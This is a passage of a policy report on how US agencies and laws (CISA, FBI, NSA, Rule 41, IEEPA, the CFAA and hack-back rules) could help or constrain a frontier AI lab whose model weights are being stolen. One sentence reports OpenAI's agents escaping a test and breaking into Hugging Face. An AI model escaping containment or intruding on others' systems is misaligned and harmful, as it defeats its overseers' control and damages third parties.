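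The exception also depends on who is using the contractor's account. A foreign officer with a stolen password is a trespasser because he has no contract with the lab. If the contractor himself is the thief, the exception does not apply because he has one. The lab may not know which of the two it is dealing with when the alarm goes off, but the banner protects it in both cases.

If an interception turns out to be unlawful, the people who carried it out can face criminal penalties and lawsuits. A prosecutor may still be able to use the intercepted electronic communications, because the Wiretap Act does not itself bar them from court.

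### What each agency offers

The national response plan makes the FBI responsible for pursuing the attacker and CISA for giving the victim technical help, and a lab needs both while a theft is under way.

| Source of help | Open to a lab without a defence contract? | What the company signs | What the agency sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Probably, if it can present itself as critical infrastructure | A request for help and its terms | Traces of the attacker on the affected network |
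| FBI | Yes | Consent forms for searches and monitoring | The machines and traffic the forms cover |
| NSA's contractor services | Usually not | A framework agreement | Internet lookups, exposed machines and what the company's analysts share |
| Active-duty military | Yes, but only through a civilian agency | Terms agreed with that agency | What those terms allow |
| National Guard | Yes, if the governor agrees | Terms agreed with the state | What those terms allow |

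The U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center* allows CISA to help non-federal organisations in any industry on request. CISA's *Cyber Incident Response* describes the service more narrowly, as one for governments and the critical infrastructure sectors. CISA staff search the victim's network, remotely or on site, for the attacker's tools and methods to find the root cause.

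Threat hunting, the search for intruders nobody has yet noticed, has a stricter test. CISA's *Cyber Threat Hunting* limits it to assets that relate to "National Critical Functions" and match government priorities. A large compute provider could argue that it qualifies as part of the information technology sector. A lab would have to argue that its model weights matter in the same way, and CISA could reject that argument.

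CISA promises no response time in either description. It is also still arranging outside support for this work and expects to award the contract in the third quarter of 2027, according to Washington Technology's *CISA sketches out timeline for incident response, threat hunting contract* (2026). Given the cuts to CISA's staff, a lab should not count on a team arriving promptly.

Companies that wanted to benefit from government intelligence without having government staff on their networks could use another CISA programme, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. Approved private firms sold intrusion detection through the programme to any American organisation, and customers did not need secure facilities or staff with security clearances, according to CISA's *Detection and Prevention* (January 2021).

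The FBI is easier to call on, because any victim of a federal crime can ask for its help. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned electricity companies, lists the paperwork in its incident checklist. Form FD-941 gives consent to a search of computers and sets out the scope of the search. Forms FD-1070 and FD-1071 cover network monitoring by the FBI or at its request. The checklist also covers who has authority to sign, which a company should establish before an incident.

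How soon agents start depends on the field office and the case. On 30 November 2026 the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign of advice to defenders. It urges companies to get to know the bureau before an attack and to decide who can act in an emergency. MeriTalk reports that, according to an FBI official, some attackers had gone from targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours. Copying over the faster connection would add 2.2 hours, so a whole theft could be over in little more than five hours.

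### The NSA's contractor services and AI Security Center

The NSA's terms are the clearest. Its *DIB Cybersecurity Services* (DIB is the defence industrial base) offers free help to any company that has an active defence contract or subcontract, or access to non-public military information. To sign up, the company emails the agency, shows that it qualifies and signs a form. This can take less than 30 minutes. The company does not have to report incidents to the NSA, though its defence contract may require it to report them elsewhere.

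The NSA offers companies four services. It looks for weaknesses in their internet-facing machines, exchanges unpublished intelligence with their analysts, and gives small businesses an automated tool that tests their networks by attacking them. The fourth service, Protective DNS, checks the domain names that a company's computers look up and blocks known malicious ones. The NSA receives data about these lookups and analyses it for signs of state hackers. The data includes the sites that the company's machines try to reach, but not what customers type into a model.

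Protective DNS might not stop the example intrusion. The relay is newly rented, so its name may not be on any blocklist, and software that connects directly to a numerical address makes no DNS lookup. The intelligence exchange is more promising because the NSA may recognise the foreign service's tools while the intruder is still moving through the lab's network.

A lab with no military business doesn't qualify for the services, however valuable its model weights are. Several frontier labs do qualify, because in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A lab that loses its defence work may lose access to the services.

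The NSA's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, works on securing AI systems. Its public output is mainly written guidance, which any lab can use without signing an agreement. In May 2025 it joined CISA, the FBI and foreign partners in publishing advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. Such guidance helps a lab prepare for an attack but doesn't give it an analyst's help during one.

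### Military and National Guard support

A lab can't ask Cyber Command for a team directly. Normally CISA, the FBI or another civilian agency asks the Pentagon, senior defence officials approve the request, and the civilian agency stays in charge. Every step takes time, and the command's teams have other work.

A governor can order a National Guard cyber unit to help a lab, which would usually ask through the state's emergency management office and doesn't need a defence contract. The unit's skills, response time and terms of assistance vary by state, so the lab should ask about them in the state that hosts its data centre, which may not be where it has its headquarters.

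The Army is trying to build such relationships before a crisis. In November 2026 it published a guide, endorsed by CISA and the FBI, to help its bases coordinate with the private owners of infrastructure they rely on. According to MeriTalk, the guide is voluntary, changes no legal authority and does not make the military responsible for civilian infrastructure. The guide might cover a data centre that runs military workloads, but probably not a training site that serves only a lab.

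### What the government has offered AI labs

The main measure in force is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a lab can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order also creates a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry, to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches distributed.

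The order states a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its specific tasks mostly address other risks. Pre-release access lets the government see what a model could do to other people's networks. The clearinghouse might help a lab patch a flaw before an intruder uses it. Neither gives a lab a monitoring service or a promise of help when someone is copying its weights.

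Testing partnerships have been of more direct use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards laboratory, tests models by agreement with their developers. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. But the flaws were in a product rather than in infrastructure, and the centre does not defend data centres.

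Congress has acted mainly through military purchasing. Section 1513 of the annual defence act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys. This could raise standards at labs that sell to the military, but it places duties on labs without offering them help.

Contact between labs and officials has also increased. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, reports that in April OpenAI ran a workshop for the Pentagon, the White House and other agencies, and that several labs met the national cyber director. These meetings were mostly about using AI to defend other organisations, but they may have given labs' security staff people to call.

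Most of the more ambitious ideas for government help are still proposals. A piece in The Cipher Brief called for regular classified threat briefings for labs, modelled on an existing programme for critical infrastructure, and for a lead agency to offer AI developers tailored security services. No such briefing programme for frontier labs is publicly known.

*Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026), a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), proposes joint testing sites, shared intelligence about AI-enabled attacks and a one-time $500 million matching credit for using frontier models to find weaknesses in critical or widely used systems. The plan is not intended to defend the labs themselves, though they might benefit from the shared intelligence.

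OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, asks governments to require model developers, the services that host models, and their users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for stronger public institutions. The proposals, none of which are law, follow the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so they address AI systems that misbehave as well as human attackers.

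### Why a company may hesitate

Customers' privacy is the most obvious reason. People type confidential information into a lab's models, and the lab's consent to a search does not cover them unless its terms of service do. But a search of the training cluster can leave that information out, because the FBI's form lets the company limit the scope. The company can exclude its serving systems and offer traffic counts before contents. Protecting customers' prompts is harder if the theft happens at a serving site, where the prompts and the weights may be on the same machines.

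A company may also worry that it is handing evidence to its opponents. The 2015 Sharing Act restricts what regulators can do with threat indicators, but a full copy of a disk contains much more than indicators. It could show that the company ignored warnings or broke a promise to customers. CISA's position is also changing. Its *Cybersecurity-Related Resources for Lawyers* describes the agency's new powers over incident reporting as "regulatory in nature", so the agency that helps a company may later be entitled to a report from it.

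Refusing government help protects a company less than it seems to, because a customer who sues can usually demand the company's logs in court whether or not the FBI has a copy. The company can have its lawyers hire a private response firm and keep the firm's advice to the lawyers separate from the technical facts that investigators need. It cannot easily control whether one agency passes material to another, so it should ask for limits on sharing before it signs an agreement.

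Foreign customers may trust an American lab less if it has an agreement with the NSA. A German bank, for example, might suspect that the agency can read its prompts. The lab can answer that the NSA's lookup data contain no prompts, and can keep its foreign serving sites out of any agreement. Turning down voluntary help would give the bank little extra privacy anyway, because American agencies can already use Section 702 to compel providers to hand over foreigners' messages. The bank may still care that the lab resists where it can.

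The hardest objection to answer is that the government may be the company's adversary in another dispute. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its Claude models. A judge later issued a preliminary injunction against the government. According to the Cato Institute, she said that disputes about surveillance and autonomous weapons were not for her court to decide. A lab in that position could reasonably wonder whether officials would use its internal records against it or withdraw help as punishment.

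A lab that shows officials more of its work may also be giving them reasons to restrict it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the classified thresholds in the June order let the government widen or narrow its review of models without public notice. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that Washington has already moved to restrict exports of one leading model.

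Still, the dispute did not end all contact between Anthropic and the government. Gold lists Anthropic among the companies at the April meeting with the national cyber director, and the company said it was working closely with federal representatives. A lab can also reduce the risk by using more than one source of help. It can get help from the FBI and CISA without a defence contract, and a private response firm can do much of the technical work if relations with Washington break down. The objection is strongest against permanent access, such as a government sensor on the network, and much weaker against a search that the company limits in writing and can stop.

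### Agreements to sign before an attack

Some consents can take effect long before an attack, but consent under the trespasser exception can't, because that exception applies only when investigators are engaged in an actual investigation. The lab should prepare the forms for that consent in advance and have someone with authority to sign them on call.

| Agreement | Who signs | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
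| A lease clause on outside help | The lab, the compute provider and any company the provider rents from | Either company may call investigators and show them agreed systems |
| Login banners and staff terms | Employees and contractors | They consent to monitoring and to disclosure to the government |
| Customer terms | Customers | What the lab may disclose during an attack |
| Draft FBI consent forms | An on-call officer at each company | Which machines agents may search or monitor, and which are excluded |
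| CISA request details and data-sharing terms | The lab and the provider | Contacts, sector and access to automated warnings |
| The NSA's framework agreement | Whichever company qualifies | Access to the contractor services |
| A contract with a private response firm | The lab's lawyers | Help that does not depend on any agency |

CISA's *AIS Interconnection Agreement* (2023) requires private companies to sign terms of use before joining the agency's automated exchange of threat indicators.

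Suppose the alarm sounds after 50 gigabytes of the 1 terabyte have left the network. Suppose also that agents start reading the intruder's traffic two hours later if the forms are ready, but 15 hours later if the companies need until the next morning to find the right people and agree on the wording. The table shows how much data has left by the time agents start, with and without the provider slowing the connection to 10 megabits a second half an hour after the alarm.

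| | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Forms ready, full speed | 140 GB | 950 GB |
| Forms ready, connection slowed | 79 GB | 282 GB |
| Forms not ready, full speed | 725 GB | 1,000 GB (all) |
| Forms not ready, connection slowed | 138 GB | 340 GB |

In the 22-hour copy, having the forms ready prevents the theft of 585 gigabytes if nobody interferes with the connection, but only 59 if the provider slows it. The clause that lets the provider act alone is therefore more valuable than any agreement with an agency. On the faster connection, even well-prepared agents arrive when the theft is nearly complete, unless the provider has already acted.

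The provider could also cut the connection, which would stop the loss and require no government form. Leaving a slow connection open lets government agents watch the intruder and learn his methods before he realises that anyone has noticed, but the lab loses another 4.5 gigabytes of its model each hour. The lab and the provider should agree beforehand on how much they are willing to lose, because the agents will have reasons to ask for another hour.

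## Government action without the owner's consent

A lab may refuse the FBI's help or not know that it needs any. The FBI can still act on a private computer if a judge approves, and since 2021 it has remotely deleted malware from thousands of them, mostly without the owners' knowledge. Only one of the three older statutes that some people cite comes close to letting the president take charge of a company's network in an emergency. The three were written for wartime communications, sanctions and military supply.

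### One warrant for many computers

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants, used to let magistrate judges approve searches of property outside their own district only in limited cases, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016). Investigators who wanted to remove one piece of malware from computers all over the country might have had to file the same application in dozens of the 94 federal court districts.

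The Supreme Court sent Congress a change to the rule in April 2016, and it took effect that December. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* traces it to two problems. More people were hiding their location online, so investigators could not tell which court to ask, and the Justice Department wanted to search computers in many districts as part of a single investigation. A magistrate judge in any district connected with the crime can now approve a remote search of computers elsewhere in either of two situations:

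- someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or the information is;
- the crime is damage to computers under the CFAA, and the damaged computers are in at least five districts.

The FBI used the second exception against PlugX, malware that lets its controller browse, copy and delete files on a Windows computer. The FBI believes that the Chinese government pays Mustang Panda, the group behind this version. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, from December 2024, shows the procedure step by step:

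1. An agent swears that there is probable cause of a crime. "Damage" in the CFAA includes any impairment of a system's integrity, and the FBI treated each PlugX infection as damage.
2. The agent describes the computers. The FBI could not list the owners, so it defined the targets by what they did: American computers whose copy of PlugX contacted one particular server and answered a request for their address.
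3. The agent explains the method. French police had gained access to that server, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI had tested the command and told the court that it left legitimate files alone.
4. The judge authorises particular acts for a fixed time. In law, the deletion is a seizure of the malware as evidence and as an instrument of the crime. The FBI asked to carry out five technical steps at any hour over 14 days, and did not ask to copy the owners' files.
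5. The FBI tells the owners, sometimes much later.

Finally, the rule requires "reasonable efforts" to give the owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt. A judge can postpone this, normally by up to 30 days, if early notice might have a harmful result such as the destruction of evidence. The FBI asked to wait until 11 January 2025, because publicity would have let the hackers alter PlugX while many computers were still infected. It then planned to ask the owners' internet providers to pass on the notice and to post announcements on government websites, all of which an owner could easily miss.

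Privacy groups had opposed the 2016 change partly for this reason. EPIC's *FRCP Rule 41 Amendments Testimony* compared remote searches with "covert entry" warrants, and argued that the change would authorise unreasonable police practices and make it harder for courts to work out how the Fourth Amendment applies to remote searches. Caldwell defended the change for the Justice Department in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants for Certain Remote Searches*, describing it as the result of three years of deliberation that included written comments and public testimony.

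The published operations have been fairly narrow, but EPIC's point about notice is still a good one. An owner who never learns of a search cannot challenge it, and the courts have so far heard mostly from the government.

### What the FBI removed and what it left

The Justice Department announced an early operation of this kind in April 2021. Hackers had used unpublished flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs companies' email, to install web shells, which are small scripts that let them return later. Many owners removed the scripts themselves. The FBI deleted one group's remaining scripts by sending a command through each one to its server.

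Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, used other people's routers to hide where its attacks on American infrastructure came from. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes how the FBI deleted the malware that joined these routers into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one controller. The PlugX operation followed, and the Justice Department reported its results in January 2025.

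In April 2026 the Justice Department announced an operation against the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU had changed the settings of TP-Link routers to send selected users who looked for sites such as Microsoft's webmail to imitations that could capture their passwords. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the FBI changed thousands of routers. A November 2026 operation targeted Gootloader, malware run by criminals rather than a state. RTTNews' *Gootloader Malware That Infected Over 25000 Systems Worldwide Dismantled* (2026) reports that its victims included the Pentagon and defence companies.

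| Target | When the FBI acted | Machines | What it removed or changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells | April 2021 | Hundreds of email servers | One group's web shells | The software flaws and any other malware |
| Volt Typhoon's botnet | December 2023 (announced January 2024) | Hundreds of routers | The malware and its links to the controllers | Obsolete routers; a restart undid the protection |
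| PlugX | August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 computers and networks | The malware | A risk of reinfection, for example from USB devices |
| GRU router network | Announced April 2026 | Thousands of routers, in more than 23 states | False address settings and the GRU's way in | Outdated routers; owners could reverse the changes |
| Gootloader | Announced November 2026 | More than 100 servers | The malware and the criminals' domain names | Probably many infected websites |

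The last entry is uncertain because the published figures measure different things. The FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026) reports more than 1,000 infected WordPress sites, but one server can host many sites.

The FBI can sometimes disrupt a botnet without accessing every infected device. Against Cyclops Blink, an earlier GRU botnet, it removed the malware only from the devices that controlled the others, which the Justice Department says disrupted the GRU's control of thousands more. In a 2024 operation against another GRU router network, the Justice Department reports that the FBI, besides deleting material from the routers, copied stolen files from them, changed their firewall rules and recorded routing information to detect any GRU attempt to counter the operation.

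A court can also let the government seize the domain names that hackers use, without anyone entering a victim's machine. Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026) describes the October 2026 seizure of seven domains belonging to tools run by Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese government contractor. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Hackers* reports that the government took down the company's botnet of more than 200,000 devices in September 2024, despite the hackers' attempts to prevent it. One of the company's tools was nevertheless running in March 2026.

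### Speed and scale

These operations show that one court can authorise work on thousands of machines, but they are slow. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) notes that Volt Typhoon's botnet had been active since at least February 2022, 22 months before the FBI disrupted it. Integrity Technology Group's botnet lasted more than four years. Uren also reports that a sister network of Volt Typhoon's botnet has more than doubled in size since the disruption.

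The courts probably caused little of this delay. An agent can swear an affidavit by telephone, as an FBI agent did for PlugX, and judges renewed the PlugX warrant every couple of weeks. Most of the time went to finding the network, learning how it worked and testing commands to make sure they would not break other people's equipment.

Even the Exchange operation, which was relatively quick, came 42 days after Microsoft disclosed the flaws. The example theft takes 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, the thief would still have copied about 45 percent of the weights after 42 days.

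### Why the method suits a single lab poorly

The change to Rule 41 helps when victims are in many districts, but a lab's weights are usually in one building or a few. Even before the change, a judge in the district where the data centre stands could issue an ordinary warrant to search it. The lab does not have to be a suspect, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that police may search an innocent party's property for evidence.

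The five-district exception might not cover the theft of model weights. It requires damage to computers, which the CFAA defines as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. An intruder who logs in with a real account and copies the weights commits a crime but may impair neither, so the exception may not apply.

The FBI's technique also depends on features that the example intrusion lacks. PlugX had a built-in delete command, and the Exchange scripts ran commands from anyone who knew how to reach them. A foreign officer who uses a contractor's account and the lab's own administrative tools may leave behind no malware that can be controlled this way. The remedy is to disable the account, which the lab can do in seconds.

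Testing would also be harder than it is for routers, where the FBI can buy the same model as the victim's and try its commands on that first. It cannot do this with a lab's training cluster, and a mistake on the cluster could destroy weeks of work. Agents would need the lab's engineers to tell them which processes are legitimate.

If a lab's engineers refuse to help, a judge may be able to order them to. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts compel third parties to give reasonable assistance with a warrant. But when the FBI obtained a court order in 2016 requiring Apple to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, Apple fought it for weeks, until the FBI got into the phone another way. A lab with good lawyers could likewise contest an order for longer than it would take an attacker to steal its weights.

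A warrant also authorises only search and seizure, which limits what agents can do to defend a network. They may copy logs and perhaps delete the intruder's malware, but they would struggle to justify redesigning the firewall or staying on the network indefinitely in case the intruder came back.

Without a warrant, the FBI might rely on the CFAA's exemption for government agencies. But Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, point out that agencies have usually had court authorisation or foreign partners for their takedowns, so no court has had to decide how far the exemption extends. The Fourth Amendment allows some emergency searches without a warrant, typically when someone's life is in danger or evidence is about to disappear. That might cover a relay server that is about to erase its files,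 but it is a much weaker basis for entering the network of a victim who has refused consent.

The method would be useful against an intruder who sent the weights through hundreds of hijacked home routers instead of a rented server. The FBI could eventually clean those routers, which might protect other labs later, but it would be too late to stop this theft.

### Three emergency and economic powers

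The three statutes give the president power over companies for different purposes. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 covers communications in wartime. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 helps the government obtain what it needs for national defence.

| Power | Trigger | What it could compel | May officials operate the company's network? |
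|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, for wired networks | The president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States | Closure of a communications facility, or its use by a government department, with compensation | Yes, for communications equipment; doubtful for the machines that train models |
| IEEPA | The president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | A freeze on foreign property, an end to dealings with foreigners, the production of records | No |
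| Defense Production Act | The president finds an order necessary or appropriate for national defence | Priority for government contracts, allocation of goods and services, the supply of information | No |

Of the powers discussed in this section, only section 706 of the Communications Act plainly lets officials run private equipment. Congress added the part on wired networks in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. The Act's definition of wire communication includes the equipment and services that support it, so a data centre's fibre lines and switches probably qualify. A court might well exclude the chips that are training a model, because they do not transmit messages for anyone.

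To stop the example intrusion, the theft of a file, under section 706, a president would first have to proclaim at least a threat of war. The president could then close the data centre's connections, which would seriously disrupt every tenant. No president is publicly known to have used the section on the internet. The section also allows action in any national emergency, but only against radio stations and some other transmitting devices, so that power would not cover a cable.

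The conditions for using IEEPA are easier to meet. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over malicious foreign cyber activity, and later presidents have renewed it. The Act applies to property in which a foreigner has an interest, and a foreign service's rental of the relay server is arguably such an interest. So even while still investigating, the Treasury could order the hosting company to freeze the account. This is probably the best use of any of the three powers in the example, but officials would need some reason to think the customer was foreign, and the Treasury would have to act unusually fast to issue an order on a Friday evening.

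IEEPA gives the government little power over the lab itself, because Americans own the weights and the machines. President Trump used IEEPA as the basis for his 2021 order on identity checks for foreign cloud customers, which shows that it can cover a compute provider's business with foreigners. But courts may resist extending it further, since the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, despite its broad wording about regulating imports.

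The government can use the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency, and the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. The government could use it to give a lab priority for security equipment, or to make a compute provider fulfil a government contract before other customers' orders. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

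In October 2023 President Biden used the Act's information power to order developers of the most powerful models to report on how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports could show officials which labs were badly defended, but they would not give anyone authority to fix the defences. The Act's power to set priorities concerns what a company supplies to others, not how it guards its own systems.

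### When protection becomes control

Most of the access an official would need to expel a spy from a lab's systems would also let the official read customers' prompts, copy the model's weights or change how the model behaves. Section 706 allows "use or control" of a facility and does not limit that use to defending the facility. A government that wanted a lab's model for its own purposes would therefore have a reason to find that the lab needed protection.

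According to press reports, the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions the company wanted. The threat came during the dispute that led to Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. That dispute did not concern the defense of the company's network, but it shows that officials may quickly turn to a broad statute when a lab refuses them something.

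The usual reply is that a president who faces a serious attack will act under whatever law is available, so Congress should write a suitable one in advance. President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, although no statute authorised it. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and the owners got their mills back undamaged after about eight weeks. A court could not undo the copying of a lab's model weights, so review before a takeover, or within hours of it, matters more for a model than it did for a steel mill.

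In 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed an emergency power over the most important private networks, which opponents called an internet "kill switch". The sponsors answered that the existing power in section 706 was broader and cruder. A revised bill in 2011 let companies challenge their inclusion in court, but Congress passed neither version, which left section 706 and its wartime wording in place.

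The rules for the electricity industry are more precise. Under a 2015 law, once the president identifies an emergency on the grid, the energy secretary can order power companies to take protective measures. An order lasts up to 15 days unless the secretary renews it. No judge has to approve it first, but the companies keep operating their own equipment. Australia and Japan have gone further and let the government itself intervene on some private systems.

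The reply is right that a defined power is safer than section 706 if the definition is narrow. Officials may use a convenient power more often than an awkward one, and a judge who hears only the government's secret evidence may rarely refuse. Congress could borrow some useful limits from the PlugX warrants, which listed each permitted act, excluded the owners' files and expired after 14 days. For a lab, it could allow an order to cut a connection and preserve logs, forbid officials to copy weights or prompts, and require a judge's approval within hours. The government would still need the lab's consent for the more ambitious kind of help, in which government specialists search the network themselves.

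### If the lab refuses or has not noticed

Suppose the lab has missed the alarm, and the NSA sees the weights arriving at the foreign service's computer. The NSA tells the FBI, which calls the lab. No statute bars that call, and it could stop the theft faster than any warrant. If an agent needs two hours to write a warrant application, the foreign service will copy another 90 gigabytes in that time at 100 megabits a second, or 900 gigabytes at 1 gigabit a second. If nobody at the lab answers, the FBI can call the compute provider, which can cut the connection if the lease allows it.

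A lab that refuses government help may still be defending itself well, perhaps with a private response firm. The FBI can pursue the relay server without the lab's agreement and can obtain a warrant for the lab's logs if it needs them.

A lab might refuse to stop the transfer because it believes the alarm is false or doesn't want to interrupt a training run that costs millions of dollars. Officials have no ordinary power to make it close the connection that evening. They could ask the provider to act, or try to freeze the relay through IEEPA. But they might be wrong about the traffic, since the lab knows its own network better than they do.

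If an intruder spends weeks inside a network before copying anything, the government has more time to get a court's approval to act. For example, if the FBI finds the contractor's stolen password on a seized server, it could get a warrant for the lab's network long before the copying begins. But it would do better to call the lab and have the password changed.

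## Acting against the attacker's systems

A company may not break into someone else's computer to recover its data. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes hack-back a crime, meaning a victim's unauthorised entry into, or damage to, the computers used to attack it. For the example lab, the ban applies from the relay server onward. The lab may tell the hosting company that its weights are on the server, but it may not log in and delete them.

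In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which private companies hack foreign criminals under government supervision. It largely leaves out foreign governments' own hackers, the attackers a frontier lab has most reason to fear.

### What the CFAA forbids

One of the two bans in the Act that matter most to a defender is on unauthorised access. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* (2015) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from a "protected computer". That term covers almost any machine on the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce or communications, so the Act still binds an engineer in California who logs in to a server in Rotterdam.

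The second ban covers anyone who knowingly sends a program or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Deleting a file counts as damage because it makes the file unavailable, even if the server still works normally.

The Act has no exception for victims or for the owners of stolen data. Owning the weights does not give the lab permission to enter the machine that holds them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* states, slightly more cautiously, that the provisions against hacking "ostensibly" make hack-back a crime too. A defendant could plead necessity or defence of property, but nothing in the Act supports either plea.

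Simple unauthorised access carries up to one year in prison for a first offence. The maximum rises to five years if the information obtained is worth more than $5,000, so a lab that copied back its own model would probably face the higher limit. Intentional damage carries up to ten years if it costs the victims at least $5,000 in a year. Conspiracy is also an offence, so the managers who approve the plan could be prosecuted along with the engineer who carries it out.

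### Decoys, beacons and account closures

Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, offer the rule of thumb that actions within an organisation's own network are generally permissible and any action beyond it carries legal risk. The table applies this rule to the example lab.

| What the lab does | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Plants decoy files on its own network and records who opens them | Lawful |
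| Closes the intruder's accounts on its own systems | Lawful |
| Asks the hosting company to suspend its customer | Lawful |
| Takes over the attacker's domain names under a court order | Lawful |
| Receives a signal from a tracking beacon after the thief has taken the file | Unsettled |
| Scans the relay from outside to see what software it runs | Unsettled |
| Installs software on the thief's computer to record keystrokes | Probably unlawful |
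| Logs in to the relay with a password the intruder left behind | Unlawful |
| Floods the relay with traffic until it stops working | Unlawful |
| Deletes the weights from the relay | Unlawful |

A hosting company could change some of these answers by inviting the lab's engineers to inspect its machine. The owner would then have authorised their access, although the customer who rents the machine might still object to a search of his files.

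Decoys suit AI labs unusually well. A lab can store a terabyte of plausible but worthless numbers under the name of its newest model. A thief downloading at 100 megabits a second would need 22 hours to copy it, and the lab could treat any attempt to open the file as hostile, since no employee would have a reason to. But the lab should not hide destructive code in the decoy, because a prosecutor could argue that it had knowingly caused the transmission of a program meant to damage someone's computer.

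A beacon, also called a canary token, typically makes any computer that opens a file contact a web address the defender controls, which reveals that computer's internet address. Raghavan and colleagues consider beacons lawful on the defender's own network but warn that a beacon that keeps reporting after the file is stolen could violate the CFAA. Courts have not settled the question. The defender can argue that she never entered the thief's computer because it contacted her, while the thief's side can argue that she planted the instruction that made it do so.

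Beacons are less useful for weights than for documents, because a file of plain numbers contains no code to run. The lab could put one in the technical notes stored with the weights, but a careful intelligence service would open those notes on a computer with no internet connection.

### Court orders against an attacker's infrastructure

A company can lawfully disrupt a hacker's servers by getting a court to order the businesses that supply them to act. The company typically sues unknown defendants, shows how they are harming it, and asks for an emergency order before they learn of the case. The order can require that a domain name be redirected or that a hosting company disable an internet address.

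Microsoft developed the method. Raghavan and colleagues describe a 2013 operation in which Microsoft worked with the FBI against a botnet that had stolen more than $500 million from financial institutions. In 2020 the company used claims under copyright, trademark, communications privacy and state tort law to get an emergency order disabling the addresses of servers that controlled Trickbot, another botnet. In 2026 Google took down dozens of domains with court authorisation. They belonged to IPIDEA, a large network that routes traffic through other people's home internet connections.

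Seizing a domain name would do little in the example, because the intruder's software can send the weights straight to a numerical address. An order like the one against Trickbot would help more, because the relay is in the United States and its owner has to obey an American judge. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, have officers seize property to stop a trade secret from spreading, without warning the person who holds it. Weights that a lab guards carefully should qualify as a trade secret, but the judge must find that an ordinary injunction would be inadequate before ordering a seizure. An injunction telling the hosting company to disconnect the server and keep its files would probably be easier to get.

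None of this is likely to happen during a 2.2-hour transfer. The lab's lawyers can shorten the delay by drafting the papers before any attack, and the hosting company can voluntarily disconnect its customer while the lawyers look for a judge.

### Proposals to let victims hack back

Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have exempted the use of beacons from prosecution and given victims of persistent intrusions a defence to criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify him, disrupt the attack or watch what he did. They would have had to notify the FBI first. The bill left them open to civil suits and did not protect anyone who destroyed other people's data.

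The bill's sponsors meant it to let victims destroy their own stolen files, which is what the example lab would want to do. But the bill did not protect victims who intruded on an intermediary's computer, defined as one used in the attack but not owned or mainly controlled by the attacker. A rented relay is hard to classify because the hosting company owns it but the attacker controls it. Neither version of the bill passed. In 2021 Senators Steve Daines and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed only that the Department of Homeland Security study the idea.

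Others have looked to letters of marque, licences under which private ships once captured enemy vessels. The Constitution lets Congress grant them, but most maritime powers gave up the practice in 1856. In 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed reviving it against foreign cybercriminals. Privateers normally had to post a bond and bring each captured ship before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful. No court plays an equivalent role after a hack, and a deleted file cannot be returned to its owner as a ship could.

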